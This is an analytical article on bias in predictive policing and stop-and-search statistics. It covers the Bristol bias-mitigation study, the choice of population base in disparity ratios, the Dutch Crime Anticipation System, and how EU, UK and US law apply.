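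The same problem affects every census variable in the reporting branch. If y is true crime, π is the reporting rate and g is any positive function of the census variables, then

y × π = (y / g) × (g × π)

Both splits fit the police records equally well, so the records can't show which is right. The network has to rely on the assumption that poverty, age and the other census variables affect reporting but not crime. Researchers could check the estimated rates against a victim survey like the one in Bogotá.

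| F1 | Baltimore | Minneapolis | Austin | Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Property crime** | | | | |
| Crime history only | 0.345 | 0.533 | 0.533 | 0.309 |
| With mobility data | 0.405 | 0.543 | 0.576 | 0.362 |
| With mobility data and the correction | 0.386 | 0.444 | 0.559 | 0.362 |
| **Violent crime** | | | | |
| Crime history only | 0.369 | 0.299 | 0.124 | 0.210 |
| With mobility data | 0.410 | 0.331 | 0.201 | 0.286 |
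| With mobility data and the correction | 0.366 | 0.287 | 0.151 | 0.215 |

The correction reduced accuracy in seven of the eight cases, but it narrowed 69% of the gaps for property crime and 85% of the gaps for violent crime by more than 5%, compared with the uncorrected mobility model. The improvement was most consistent for statistical parity and false positive rates. For violent crime, all 16 gaps between Black and white residents narrowed.

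However, the corrected model's advantage is much smaller when it is compared with the simplest model, which uses only crime history. The corrected model had narrower gaps in 58% of comparisons for property crime and 54% for violent crime. Much of the correction therefore seems to reverse the effect of adding mobility data. For violent crime in Baltimore, Minneapolis and Chicago, it also removed nearly all, or more than all, of the accuracy gained from that data, so a city could get a similar forecast without buying location data or estimating reporting rates.

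The trade-off is clearest in Minneapolis, where the correction narrowed 92% of the gaps for property crime, more than in any other city, but F1 fell from 0.543 to 0.444. Flagging every tract would have given an F1 of 0.56 and closed every gap in parity and in both error rates.

Wu also tested a more common remedy, which adds a penalty during training if the model predicts more crime per head for minority residents than for white residents. It narrowed 58% of the gaps for property crime and 71% for violent crime. But accuracy could fall sharply. In Austin, for example, F1 for violent crime fell from 0.201 to 0.090. Unlike the reporting correction, the penalty applies whether or not a difference in predicted crime is real.

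### Accuracy tests that mislead

The lost accuracy is hard to interpret because F1 compares the forecast with police records. If the model flags a tract where a robbery went unreported, that counts as a false positive. Both a perfect correction for unreported crime and a bad one would therefore lose accuracy on this test. The loss isn't inevitable, though. Elsewhere in the dissertation, a statistical model of unreported crime improved both accuracy and fairness in long-term forecasts.

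Other tests can make a correction look better than it is. *Mitigating Age-related Bias in Predictive Policing Algorithms* (2023) describes an attempt to reduce age bias in the Strategic Subject List, a Chicago police system that scored people from 0 to 500. The score was meant to reflect a person's chance of being involved in a shooting, as a victim or an offender. Every person under 30 in the cleaned data scored above 250, the study's threshold for high risk.

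The correction relabelled people with scores between 250 and 350 as low risk if they had never been arrested for violence or drugs and had never been shot. The researchers also removed some low-risk people from the data to make the high-risk and low-risk classes equal in size. The gap between the shares of younger and older people predicted to be high risk then fell from 85 to 31 percentage points, while accuracy rose from 83% to 90%.

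The two accuracy figures aren't comparable, because the researchers changed the labels they used to calculate accuracy. The figures therefore don't support the study's claim that fairness need not reduce accuracy. They also measure how well the model reproduced a set of risk labels, not how well it predicted shootings. The relabelling may still be sensible, since it is hard to justify calling a 22-year-old high risk if they have no record of violence, drugs or victimisation.

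### Bristol: removing race and religion

The simplest remedy is to remove protected characteristics from the data. Bo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Failing on Bias Mitigation*, tested this and four other methods on public data from Bristol, England. They built their own models rather than studying a system in use. The models estimated the number of crimes per 1,000 residents in each of Bristol's 34 wards, the areas that elect city councillors.

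The data consist of 2,481 rows covering different wards, years and types of crime. The inputs cover race, religion, jobs by industry, disadvantaged pupils, free school meals, school absence and youth offenders. The best model, a random forest, reached an R² of 0.94 when trained on data from 2016–2021 and tested on data from 2022.

That figure is less impressive than it looks. Some types of crime are far more common than others, and ward rates usually change slowly, so repeating the 2021 figures might have done almost as well. The researchers also matched inputs to crime rates from the same year, but a real forecast for 2022 couldn't have used that year's data on school absences or youth offenders.

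To measure fairness, Bo and colleagues split the wards into two sets at the midpoint between the lowest and highest share of residents in a group. They then compared the average size of the model's errors in the two sets. The table gives this difference, in crimes per 1,000 residents, for a neural network, this time trained on a random 80% of the data and tested on the rest.

| Wards split by share of residents who are | Gap with race and religion as inputs | Gap without them |
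|---|---|---|
| Hindu | 13.86 | 12.62 |
| Chinese | 13.43 | 13.50 |
| Caribbean | 7.11 | 5.01 |
| Buddhist | 4.66 | 4.76 |
| White | 2.52 | 0.64 |
| African | 0.04 | 0.46 |

Removing race and religion barely changed the two largest gaps. Bo and colleagues explain that other inputs, such as those about pupils and jobs, indirectly reflect race and religion. With only 34 wards, a model may be able to identify a particular ward from its jobs and schools. But removing race and religion did reduce five of the 12 measured gaps by more than 25%, including the gap for white residents.

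A gap of 13.5 means that the errors were larger in one set of wards, but it doesn't show whether the model predicted too much or too little crime there. These gaps therefore can't show whether residents would get too many patrols or too few.

The study also can't show how age structure affects fairness, because its data appendix lists no variable for residents' ages. The data on pupils and youth offenders don't give the share of residents in any age band. The number of youth offenders also depends on whom the police catch.

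### How much of the gap comes from one busy ward?

Chinese residents make up less than 1% of the population in most wards, but 7.6% in Central, the ward that covers the city centre. The midpoint between the lowest and highest share is about 4%, and few wards besides Central, if any, can be above it, so the "Chinese" gap is probably mostly a comparison between Central and the rest of Bristol.

Central also has an unusually high crime rate. Bristol City Council's *JSNA Health and Wellbeing Profile 2026/27* reports 459.3 recorded crimes per 1,000 residents there in 2025/26, compared with 135.5 for the whole city and about 50 in the safest wards. Errors measured in crimes per 1,000 residents will be larger where the rate is higher. If a model is wrong by 10% everywhere, its error is about 46 crimes per 1,000 residents in Central and about 5 in the safest wards.

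A rough calculation suggests that this could account for the entire gap. The neural network's average error was 5.09. If Central was the only ward in the high group and had one row in 34, a gap of 13.43 implies an average error of about 18.1 in Central, 3.9 times the 4.7 elsewhere. Central's crime rate in 2025/26 was about 3.8 times the rate in the rest of Bristol, so the model's percentage error may have been about the same in Central as elsewhere. This is an inference, since it compares different years and assumes that no other ward was in the high group.

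Part of Central's high rate probably comes from dividing by residents, since a city centre draws many people who live elsewhere. If three times as many people were present in Central, on average, as lived there, the rate per person present would be about 153 per 1,000, and a 10% error would shrink from 46 to 15 per 1,000. Much of the gap would disappear even though the number of crimes and the quality of the forecast stayed the same.

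The Bristol data can't show how large this effect is, because they don't include a count of the people present. The model uses jobs data as a rough measure of how many people work in each ward, but it still predicts a rate per resident. Bo and colleagues could test the explanation by leaving Central out, by reporting errors as percentages, or by predicting the number of crimes and then comparing the errors per person present.

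### Four standard corrections

Bo and colleagues tried four ways of giving the smaller set of wards more influence during training:

- Oversampling repeats rows from the smaller set until both sets are the same size.
- MixUp creates artificial rows by averaging pairs of real rows from the same set.
- Perturbation repeats rows but adds a little random noise to the numbers.
- Reweighting keeps the original rows but makes errors in the smaller set count for more.

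They tested these corrections on the gaps for Chinese, Middle Eastern, Christian and Buddhist residents, using four types of model and two ways of splitting the data. The gap shrank by more than 25% in only nine of the 128 results, and it grew in many others. When the models were tested on 2022 data, MixUp cut the random forest's gap for Chinese residents from 14.5 to 9.8, while reweighting raised it to 20.3. Perturbation raised the neural network's gap from 13.2 to 24.4.

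None of these methods adds information about new places. If Central is the only ward in its set, oversampling repeats Central's history, and MixUp averages Central's rows with each other. Under the study's formula, reweighting would make each of Central's rows count 33 times as much as a row from any other ward. A model could then fit Central's past data closely and still fail to predict later crime there.

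Results also varied between runs. In the random split, MixUp reduced the neural network's gap for Chinese residents from 13.5 to 9.3 on average over ten runs. The standard deviation was 4.0, so a council that trained the model only once could easily have seen almost no improvement.

Correcting for one group can also miss problems that appear when an auditor combines race and religion. The gap for African residents was only 0.04. But among wards with a high African share, the average error gap between wards with high and low shares of a religious group was 4.46, compared with 0.43 among the other wards. A ward with many African and many Muslim residents may have few African Muslims, so the data don't support Bo and colleagues' interpretation that error rates are high for African individuals. Splitting 34 wards by two characteristics also leaves few wards in some combinations, so a single unusual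 ward can have a large effect.

### When the data go out of date

Bo and colleagues blame much of the failure on changes in the data over time, known as data drift. About 58% of the inputs changed significantly between 2016 and 2022. Recorded crime fell during the lockdowns of 2020/21 and then rose again. The share of pupils eligible for free school meals started rising after the government changed the rules in April 2018. If a model used free school meals as a sign of poverty, its measure of poverty in a ward would rise even if families' incomes had stayed the same.

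Drift undermines the corrections because they balance the groups in the training data, and that balance may no longer hold when the model makes its forecasts. Consistent with this, the corrections worked six times in 64 when the researchers mixed all the years together, and three times in 64 when they tested on 2022. With so few successes, though, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The data on race and religion have the opposite problem. They come from the 2021 census, but the researchers used them for every year from 2016 to 2022, so they don't reflect changes in the population. According to City Population's *City of Bristol*, Central ward had 12,415 residents in 2011, 18,390 in 2021 and an estimated 22,492 in 2024. Its ethnic mix may have changed considerably as it grew, so a correction based on the 2021 shares could give extra weight to the wrong wards.

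An old population count also distorts the crime rate. Central ward had 10,330 recorded crimes in 2025/26. Dividing by the 2024 population estimate gives the council's rate of 459 per 1,000 residents, but using the 2021 census count would give 562, which is 22% higher.

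## Reading and Slough: which population to compare police stops with

The choice of population also affects how analysts measure unequal treatment by the police. The usual measure is a disparity ratio, which compares stops per head in two ethnic groups, with residents as the base:

disparity ratio = (stops of group A / residents in group A) ÷ (stops of group B / residents in group B)

British police can stop and search people in public, but in most cases they need reasonable grounds to suspect that the person is carrying something such as drugs or a weapon. The Home Office's *Exploration of an alternative approach to calculating stop and search rates* (2021) compares the search rates for Black and white people in London. In the year to March 2021, the Metropolitan Police searched Black people 106,996 times and white people 119,870 times. The 2011 census counted 1,088,447 Black and 4,881,636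 white residents, so there were 98.3 searches per 1,000 Black residents and 24.6 per 1,000 white residents, a ratio of 4.0.

The ratio for England and Wales that year was 8.7, although it was 4.0 in London and 6.1 everywhere else. The national ratio is higher than both because London police search everyone more often, and about 60% of Black people live in London. If police had searched Black people at the white rate in each of the two areas, they would still have made about 17 searches per 1,000 Black people, twice the national white rate of 8.5. The actual rate was 74.3, about 4.3 times that. So where people live accounts for a factor of two in the national ratio, and whether that is unfair depends on why police search so much more in London.

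Police made 528,582 searches in England and Wales in 2024/25, according to StopWatch's *Normalising suspicionless stop and search* (2025). The ratio has fallen since 2021. The Home Office minister Sarah Jones gave it as 3.8 in a May 2026 parliamentary answer titled *Stop and Search*, and called the disparity unacceptable. Some of the fall probably comes from better population figures. Replacing the 2011 census with 2020 estimates alone lowered London's ratio from 4.0 to 3.7.

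Ratios for places with few minority residents are especially unstable. Dorset Police's *Stop and Search Performance Report* gives a ratio of 13.04 for January to March 2026, when about 27 of the force's 481 searches (5.6%) were of Black people. Five fewer of those searches would have cut the ratio to about 10.6. The force also warns that it stops people away from where they live.

### Comparing stops with the people on the street

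In 1999, Sir William Macpherson's official inquiry into the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager, found institutional racism in the Metropolitan Police. Statewatch's *UK*, a feature on the search statistics, quotes the inquiry's view that it was pointless for police to justify the racial disparity in searches mainly by other factors. The Home Office then commissioned a large research programme, which tested one of those factors, the possibility that the people in public places where police make stops, known as the available population, differ from the residents.

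For *Profiling Populations Available for Stops and Searches*, Miller (2000) and the consultancy MVA measured this population in five areas. They found the zones where police made most of their stops and used video cameras and observers in vehicles to record who was walking and driving there. They compared the results with police records and the resident population.

Police tended to stop and search white people at a relatively high rate and Asian people at a low one, compared with each group's share of the people available to be stopped. Black people were over-represented in some places and under-represented in others. Miller concluded that there was no general pattern of bias against minority groups.

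*In Proportion* (Waddington, Stenson and Don, 2004) repeated the study in Reading and Slough, two towns west of London. It too found that police had not stopped minorities disproportionately, compared with the people available to be stopped. It also examined how well officers could see the people they were stopping. Officers can't select a driver by race if they can't make out the driver's face, so this check doesn't depend on a population count. The paper found little evidence that officers had singled out minorities.

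University of Reading's *In Proportion* (2003), which announced the research, put the national ratio at about eight, a striking contrast with the figures for Reading and Slough. But some of the contrast may come from looking at particular towns instead of the whole country, as the London figures suggest.

A hypothetical town centre shows how much the base can matter. Its shops and colleges attract people from more diverse towns nearby.

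| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| People on the street when police make stops | 3,600 | 1,900 |
| Searches in a year | 180 | 100 |
| Searches per 1,000 residents | 20 | 100 |
| Searches per 1,000 people on the street | 50 | 52.6 |

The ratio is 5 with residents as the base and 1.05 with the people on the street. The two are connected by

searches / residents = (searches / people available) × (people available / residents)

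The first factor on the right, which reflects whom officers select from the people around them, is 1.05 times as high for Black people as for white people. The second, which reflects how exposed each group is to being stopped, is 4.75 times as high. Multiplying the two gives about 5.

### Why exposure may also be unfair

Bowling and Phillips, in *Disproportionate and Discriminatory* (2007), argue that the available population is not a neutral base for comparison. Unemployment, exclusion from school, homelessness and night work all affect how much time people spend on the street, and are linked to ethnicity. Police don't control these factors, but a ratio that adjusts for them leaves out any unfairness they cause.

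They also object that police help determine who counts as available. The Home Office researchers measured the population only in the zones where 70 to 80% of the stops took place. Someone who never entered such a zone counted as "unavailable", even if they spent every evening on a street that police rarely visited.

Suppose a city has two districts with equal crime and 10,000 people on the street in each. In North, 8,000 of them are Black and 2,000 are white, and in South the numbers are reversed. Police carry out 900 searches in North and 100 in South, choosing people at random within each district. Across the city, where the two groups are the same size, they search Black people 740 times and white people 260 times, a ratio of 2.8. But a researcher who studied only North, where 90% of the searches happen, would find 90 searches per 1,000 people in both groups, a ratio of one. The citywide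 disparity comes entirely from where police chose to search, so comparing searches with the street population of North alone would miss it.

Whether this happens in practice depends on whether crime justifies where police make stops. The Home Office study compared the locations of stops and crimes in two of its five areas. The locations matched fairly well, but some stops were concentrated in places with many minority residents where local crime rates did not seem to justify them. Even a perfect match would not prove that crime justified the stops, because recorded crime can depend on where officers patrol. Waddington and colleagues accept that minorities may be more exposed to searches even if officers select proportionately from the people available.

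Surveys avoid some of these problems by asking a national sample about their experiences. In the British Crime Survey, Black respondents were still more likely to say police had stopped them in a vehicle after researchers controlled for factors including age, sex, car ownership, unemployment, living in London and going out after dark more than three times a week. Lifestyle is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap. But how often people go out in the evening doesn't show which streets they use, so the survey can't separate the effect of whom officers choose to stop from the effect of where they patrol.

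The available population is therefore a good base for testing whether officers choose fairly among the people they encounter, but a poor one for testing whether the force sent them to the right places. The resident ratio combines both effects and works best for areas large enough that most people searched there also live there.

### Using crime suspects as the base

The Home Office's 2021 analysis used suspects in selected violent crimes as another base for comparison. London had 19,304 records of Black suspects and 25,289 of white suspects, which gives 5.5 searches per Black suspect and 4.7 per white suspect.

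| Base for London, year to March 2021 | Black–white ratio | Asian–white ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Residents, 2011 census | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| Residents, 2020 estimates | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| Suspects in selected violent crimes | 1.2 | 1.7 |

The new base removed most of the disparity for Black people but increased it for Asian people. The largest change was in Richmond upon Thames, a mostly white borough, where the Black–white ratio fell from 13.5 to 1.3.

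Violent crime suspects are a questionable base because 69% of searches of London's main type were for drugs. Drug suspects would fit better, but police find many of them by searching people, so the base would partly depend on the searches it was meant to test. Ethnicity was also missing from about 40% of the violent crime records. Even a ratio of one would not show that the searches were justified, because the police code of practice doesn't let officers base suspicion on generalisations about a group, however many suspects it has.

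The Mayor of London reports that, as of February 2026, Black Londoners were 3.4 times as likely as white Londoners to be searched. According to The London Weekly, a large study of London released in 2026 made a broader adjustment that included deprivation and health inequalities, and still found 9% more searches of Black Londoners than expected, or over 4,300 extra a year.

Those figures imply about 52,000 searches of Black Londoners a year. Given the ratio of 3.4, there would have been about 37,000 fewer if police had searched them at the white rate. The number of "extra" searches is therefore 4,300 if deprivation and ill health count as acceptable explanations, and roughly 37,000 if they don't. The study also found that officers gave vaguer and more subjective grounds for searching Black Londoners. That evidence is useful because it compares the searches themselves and needs no population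 base.

### When to adjust for age

Most minority groups in England and Wales are younger than the White British population, and police mainly search young men. In the year to March 2021, males aged 15 to 34 made up 13% of the population but 70% of searches. If they made up 26% of one group, and police searched people of the same age and sex equally often whatever their ethnicity, that group's search rate would be about 1.66 times the average (2 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 74/87). Age and sex could therefore explain part of a ratio of 3.8, but probably not most of it.

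The British Crime Survey also found a gap between Black and white males of similar age. Police had stopped 39% of Black males aged 16 to 29 in the previous year, compared with 25% of white males of that age. This gap isn't comparable with the much larger ratio of six that Bowling and Phillips give for searches per resident in 2005/06, because the survey figure includes stops without a search and counts each person once, however often police stopped them. Among people stopped in cars, 14% of Black respondents had been stopped at least five times, compared with 4% of white respondents.

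Adjusting for age makes sense when the question is whether officers treat Black and white 20-year-olds differently. It is wrong for measuring how many searches each community experiences, because a younger community really does experience more of them. Adjusting for age also assumes that police have good reasons to search young people so often. If many of those searches are unnecessary, they fall mostly on groups with more young people, and an age-adjusted ratio would hide this.

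British police rules make that assumption harder to defend, because an officer can't use age as the reason for a search, either alone or combined with race. A higher search rate for young people therefore needs another justification, such as specific behaviour or intelligence about a crime.

### Could phone data provide a better base?

The Home Office suggests daytime population as another possible base, but said in 2021 that the figures were not available. Phone data could supply hourly counts of people present, but location datasets rarely record ethnicity. An analyst would have to infer it from the area where each phone's owner lives, which could make a disparity appear where none exists.

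Suppose a neighbourhood is 20% Black and 80% white, and its Black residents are younger and go into town in the evening twice as often as its white residents. Of every 120 visitors from there, 40 are Black and 80 are white. An analyst who assumed that visitors had the same ethnic mix as the neighbourhood would count 24 Black and 96 white visitors. If police searched 5% of each group, they would search two Black and four white visitors. Dividing these searches by the analyst's counts would give search rates of 8.3% for Black visitors and 4.2% for white visitors, a ratio of two, even though police had searched both groups at the same rate.

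Uneven coverage could add to this error. If a dataset captured a smaller share of visitors from mostly Black neighbourhoods than from mostly white ones, the inferred count of Black visitors would be too low relative to the white count, which would raise the ratio further. An auditor who weights a forecast's errors by the people present would need to check for the same problems.

Phone counts would also include people in offices and restaurants, whom a patrol is unlikely to stop. The Home Office study's cameras covered far fewer places and hours, but they counted people on the street.

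If police record where the people they stop live, they can compare stops of local residents with the local population and don't need to count crowds. The Home Office cites an analysis of COVID-19 fines in which allowing for where people lived generally reduced the disparity. But this comparison leaves out visitors, who may be most of the people police search in a nightlife district.

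## The Netherlands: a national police forecasting system and the law that governs such systems

From May 2017 to December 2025, police teams across the Netherlands could use the Crime Anticipation System (CAS) to help decide where to send officers, which affects whom they search. CAS divided the country into squares of 125 by 125 metres and forecast where and when crimes such as burglary and street robbery were most likely. Enough of its documents are public to trace which facts about residents it used, and roughly when the police removed them.

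### From a map square to a forecast

Dick Willems, a statistician with the Amsterdam police, developed the system. *CAS*, his set of slides from 2014, describes the early version. The Amsterdam grid had 38,416 squares. Willems excluded open water, pasture and other empty areas, which left 11,500. He collected data on each square at two-week intervals over three years. The inputs included past crimes in the square and its neighbours, the distance to known offenders' homes and to the nearest motorway exit, the number of bars and other businesses, and official statistics about residents. A neural network learned how these inputs related to crime in the following two weeks.

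Willems also gave a simplified version. An average square had a 1.4% chance of a burglary in a fortnight. The chance was 4.7% if the square had had a burglary in the last three months, 6.1% if the ten closest known burglars also lived less than 400 metres away on average, and 7.2% if there had also been a burglary in the last four weeks.

CAS marked the riskiest 3% of squares and then estimated which eight-hour shifts were riskiest. In one fortnight in early 2014, the marked squares contained 45 of Amsterdam's 218 burglaries. There were about 345 marked squares, so at least 87% of them had no recorded burglary.

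The forecasts of when crimes would happen had another weakness. According to van Schie's doctoral dissertation, *The datafication of race ethnicity*, police seldom know exactly when a burglary happened, so the database uses the midpoint of the possible period. If a victim was out from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., the burglary is recorded as happening at 1 p.m. The forecast may therefore partly reflect the midpoint of people's working day.

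### Accuracy and results

*Predictive policing* (Mali, Bronkhorst-Giesen and den Hengst, 2017) evaluated CAS for the Dutch Police Academy. In Amsterdam, the marked squares contained 13.5% of burglaries on average, 4.5 times what a random 3% of squares would contain. A higher figure of about 40% also counted burglaries in adjoining squares. But each square has eight neighbours, so the marked squares and their neighbours could cover up to 27% of the map. Counted this way, the evaluation's own average was 30.6%, barely above the 27% expected by chance if the marked squares were all far apart. They probably clustered, which would mean they covered less of the map and beat chance by more, but nobody had measured the area covered.

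Mali and colleagues also reviewed an earlier test in 14 Amsterdam neighbourhoods. A forecast counted as right if CAS had marked a neighbourhood and a burglary followed, and as wrong if only one of these happened. CAS scored 33% in January 2014, and the evaluators said chance would give 28.8%. That comparison is mistaken, because 28.8% is the average probability of getting exactly the observed number of matches, not the average score from guessing. In the week they worked through, CAS marked three neighbourhoods and burglars struck in five. Two neighbourhoods were in both groups, so CAS scored two out of six. Marking three neighbourhoods at random would have scored about 17% on average, so CAS did about twice as well as guessing that week.

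The system often marked the same squares. Across 98 forecasts between the end of 2011 and September 2015, about 85% of squares never ranked in the top 3%, while 79 squares (0.8% of the total) did so more than three quarters of the time. Those 79 squares accounted for at least a fifth of all top-3% rankings. Amsterdam first piloted CAS in 2014, according to VICE (2020), so the earlier forecasts must have been made retrospectively, and police could not have used them to direct patrols. But if police act on forecasts like these, people in the same few squares will repeatedly get extra patrols.

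Four police teams then tried CAS from September 2015 to February 2016. Burglaries in their areas fell 5.5% compared with the same months a year earlier, from 1,116 to 1,055, while the national total fell 13.9%. Mali and colleagues found no sign that the system had reduced burglary. This was a weak test of the forecasts because the teams often didn't act on them. The team in The Hague's Hoefkade district, for example, frequently had no officers to spare. The police still made CAS available nationwide in May 2017, and DutchNews.nl's *Dutch police to use data mining to predict burglary and muggings* (2017) reported that the Amsterdam trials had been "so successful" that the system was going national.

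### Which facts about residents CAS used

The evaluation lists every variable in the pilot version, including 16 from Statistics Netherlands. Together with van Schie's 2017 list and later official documents, it shows how the inputs changed.

| Version | Facts about residents and their homes | Other main inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2015–16 | Numbers of residents, men, women and "non-Western" residents; average age; household types and size; incomes and benefits; number and value of homes | Past burglaries and robberies; known offenders nearby; number of addresses |
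| National system, 2017 | The same list without "non-Western" residents | Past crimes; "suspects" nearby |
| After 2022 | None | Past crimes; suspects nearby |

"Non-Western" was a Dutch statistical category, mainly for people with at least one parent born in Turkey, Africa, Latin America or most of Asia. Van Schie dates its removal from CAS to 2017 in the text, but to before 2017 in the accompanying table. The pilot version included the variable, and DutchNews.nl reported in May 2017 that CAS did not include ethnicity, so the police must have removed it between the pilot and that report. Willems told a Dutch newspaper that ethnicity was a "politically incorrect variable". Van Schie found no official reason for the change.

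As far as these lists show, CAS never had a good measure of age structure. It used average age, which can be the same in districts whose residents have very different ages. A district where half the residents are 10 and half are 40 has an average age of 25, the same as one where everyone is a 25-year-old student. The pilot version also had no count of the people present, even for street robbery. The Amsterdam version had at least used bars and other businesses, which partly indicate where visitors go.

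The population data were also coarse. They described whole postcode areas, so every square in an area got the same values, and most came in only five categories. According to the evaluation, past crime largely determined the pilot forecasts, and the other variables mattered little or not at all. The police therefore took the risk of using ethnicity and poverty data in the pilot for almost no gain in accuracy.

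### What the remaining variables could still carry

Van Schie suggests two reasons why the police could drop the ethnicity variable without harming the forecasts. Ethnicity may not have helped to predict crime, or the other variables may already have carried the same information, since income, benefits and household type could together act as a proxy for ethnicity. The proxy explanation is plausible, given what happened in Bristol when researchers removed race and religion, but Van Schie does not measure whether the variables had this effect.

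The format of the data makes it more plausible, because six variables with five categories each allow 15,625 combinations. A flexible model might identify a particular postcode area from its combination and learn how much crime police usually record there. It could then treat a largely Moroccan-Dutch area differently from its neighbours without any data on residents' ethnicity.

Dutch officials have faced the same objection to a tool that predicts whether individual offenders will reoffend. DutchNews.nl (2026) reports that researchers warned the justice ministry in 2020 that the tool's use of postcodes could lead indirectly to ethnic profiling. An official replied that there had been enough scientific evidence to treat neighbourhood and income as relevant. The same variable can predict crime and also indicate ethnicity.

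The system kept using data on suspects after it had dropped all the population data. The pilot version counted known burglars and robbers who lived within 500 metres and within one kilometre of a square and had been active in the past six months. By 2017, the police called them "suspects" instead of "known offenders" but kept the same definition. A suspect may not have been convicted, so this input depends partly on whom officers choose to investigate. If they investigate one ethnic group more readily, squares near that group's homes will look riskier.

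The Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid El Abassi (DENK)* (2026), justice minister Van Weel's written answers to the lower house of parliament, confirms that CAS used neighbourhood statistics on age, households and income up to and including 2022. The Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, the official description of the last version, mentions only crimes and nearby suspects over a 12-week period. It also gives the method as logistic regression, much simpler than the neural network of 2014. Even without the population data, CAS still used crime records, and the Oakland simulation produced unequal patrols from such records alone.

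### Nobody checked for bias, and then the police stopped

*An audit of 9 algorithms used by the Dutch government*, published by the Netherlands Court of Audit in May 2022, found that the police did not check CAS for bias. Dilan Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, then justice minister, replied in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Mutluer (PvdA) en Van Baarle (DENK)* (2022) that the auditors had judged 23 of the police's safeguards effective, and that many of the other problems concerned poor documentation. She said CAS did not use origin or nationality, but conceded she could not rule out indirect distinctions between groups. She asked the police to check the model and its data for bias.

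Yeşilgöz-Zegerius also argued that crime history came mainly from citizens' reports, which limited the effect of the police's own bias. This is a reasonable defence for burglary, although the Bogotá study shows that reporting can be unequal too. It is weaker for drug dealing, which she listed among the crimes CAS covered, because few people report buying drugs.

The police phased out CAS from 1 December 2025. Van Weel said that it no longer met the police's current standards for algorithms, that its exact operational value was unclear, and that fixing the shortcomings would take more effort than it was worth. He said the police had received no indications of actual discrimination. This is weak evidence that none occurred because, as van Schie points out, the Dutch police had not systematically recorded whom they stopped, why, and what background those people had. Van Weel accepted that CAS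 might have led to more intensive policing of some neighbourhoods.

### EU law: a ban on scoring people, not places

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling, or from an assessment of the person's personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone. The Act's preamble lists nationality, place of residence and number of children among the characteristics that can't justify such a prediction on their own. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime.

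The ban concerns tools like the one Dutch police used from 2015 to predict whether individuals would become violent. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Police cease using algorithm that predicts future violent behaviour* cites an investigation which found that people with Antillean, Moroccan or Somali backgrounds consistently received higher scores until mid-2017. Whether the ban would cover such a tool depends on the word "solely", because a score that also used verified facts about a specific crime might fall outside it.

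Under the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines, the ban does not in principle cover place-based crime prediction, because it does not assess a specific individual. This changes if police use a place's score to judge the risk posed by a particular person, such as a resident. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

CAS forecast crime for squares of about 1.6 hectares, but its forecasts could still direct police attention to individuals. If a square scored highly mainly because a known burglar lived 100 metres away, officers patrolling it might in practice be watching that person. The forecast would still be for a place, so the ban probably wouldn't apply unless somebody used the forecast to assess that person.

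The Act allows "high-risk" systems but sets requirements for them, including risk management, checks on data quality, documentation and human oversight. The high-risk list for police covers AI that assesses a person's risk of becoming a victim, AI that assesses a person's risk of offending without relying solely on profiling, AI that profiles people during an investigation, and tools that assess the reliability of evidence. A forecast of burglaries per square does not clearly fit any of these, although one entry could arguably apply because it covers the past criminal behaviour of "groups" as well as individuals. Van Weel read the high-risk category more broadly and told parliament that it covers systems intended to predict offences or reoffending.

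These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on 2 December 2027 as the new date for this group of systems. The delay doesn't affect the ban.

A simple enough forecasting system might not count as AI under the Act. The government told the Tweede Kamer in an earlier letter that CAS had no AI component. That seems wrong for the 2014 version, which used a neural network, since the Act covers systems that infer from data how to produce predictions. The claim is easier to defend for the last version, which used logistic regression, because separate Commission guidelines exclude some established uses of that method. Both kinds of model can reproduce bias in the records, whether or not they count as AI.

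### UK law: a duty to find out

Britain's Equality Act 2010 prohibits discrimination based on age and race, which includes ethnic and national origin. Police can justify treating people less favourably because of their age if this is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim, but they generally have no such defence for direct race discrimination. The Act's rules on services and public functions don't protect under-18s from age discrimination, so a 17-year-old has less protection than a 19-year-old against a police practice that singles out the young.

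When a place-based model uses age structure, the more likely legal problem is racial discrimination. The Act prohibits indirect discrimination, in which a practice that applies to everyone puts one group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. Suppose a force sends extra patrols to districts with many residents aged 15 to 24, and these are mostly districts where minorities live. A claimant would have to show that the patrols disadvantaged minorities, for example by leading to more searches. The force could respond that the patrols were a proportionate way to reduce violence. That defence would depend partly on how accurate the forecast was and whether a less unequal method was available.

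The Act also imposes a public sector equality duty, which requires a police force to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate unlawful discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. The duty concerns how the force makes decisions and does not require equal results. A force can breach it even if no one proves that discrimination occurred.

In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached the equality duty by using live facial recognition without properly checking whether the software was biased by race or sex. The force had scanned faces in public places and compared them with a watchlist. The court had no clear evidence that the software was biased. The supplier had refused to disclose its training data, citing commercial confidentiality, and officers reviewed each match, but the court held that neither fact excused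 the force. It also found a breach of the right to private life, because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras.

The same reasoning would probably apply to a crime forecast. A force could not assume that its model was fair just because the inputs excluded ethnicity or an analyst reviewed the map before officers left the station. The failure to check CAS for bias would have been a serious legal problem for a British force. However, *Bridges* did not specify how to measure bias in a forecast for a place, or how much bias is acceptable.

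### US law: strict about race, lenient about age

The US Constitution guarantees everyone the equal protection of the laws, but courts examine some distinctions much more closely than others. If a government classifies people by race, it must show that the classification is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a test called strict scrutiny. A classification by age needs only a rational connection to a legitimate purpose. In *Massachusetts Board of Retirement v. Murgia* (1976), the Supreme Court used this test to uphold a law that made state police officers retire at 50, however fit they were.

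An American police force could therefore use age structure in a forecast with little constitutional risk, while using the share of Black residents would invite a challenge under strict scrutiny. The risk would remain low even if age is a proxy for race. In *Washington v. Davis*, another 1976 case, about a test for police recruits in Washington, D.C., the Supreme Court held that a racially unequal effect does not by itself violate the Constitution. A challenger must prove that officials intended to discriminate, which would be very hard if a developer included age because it improved the forecast.

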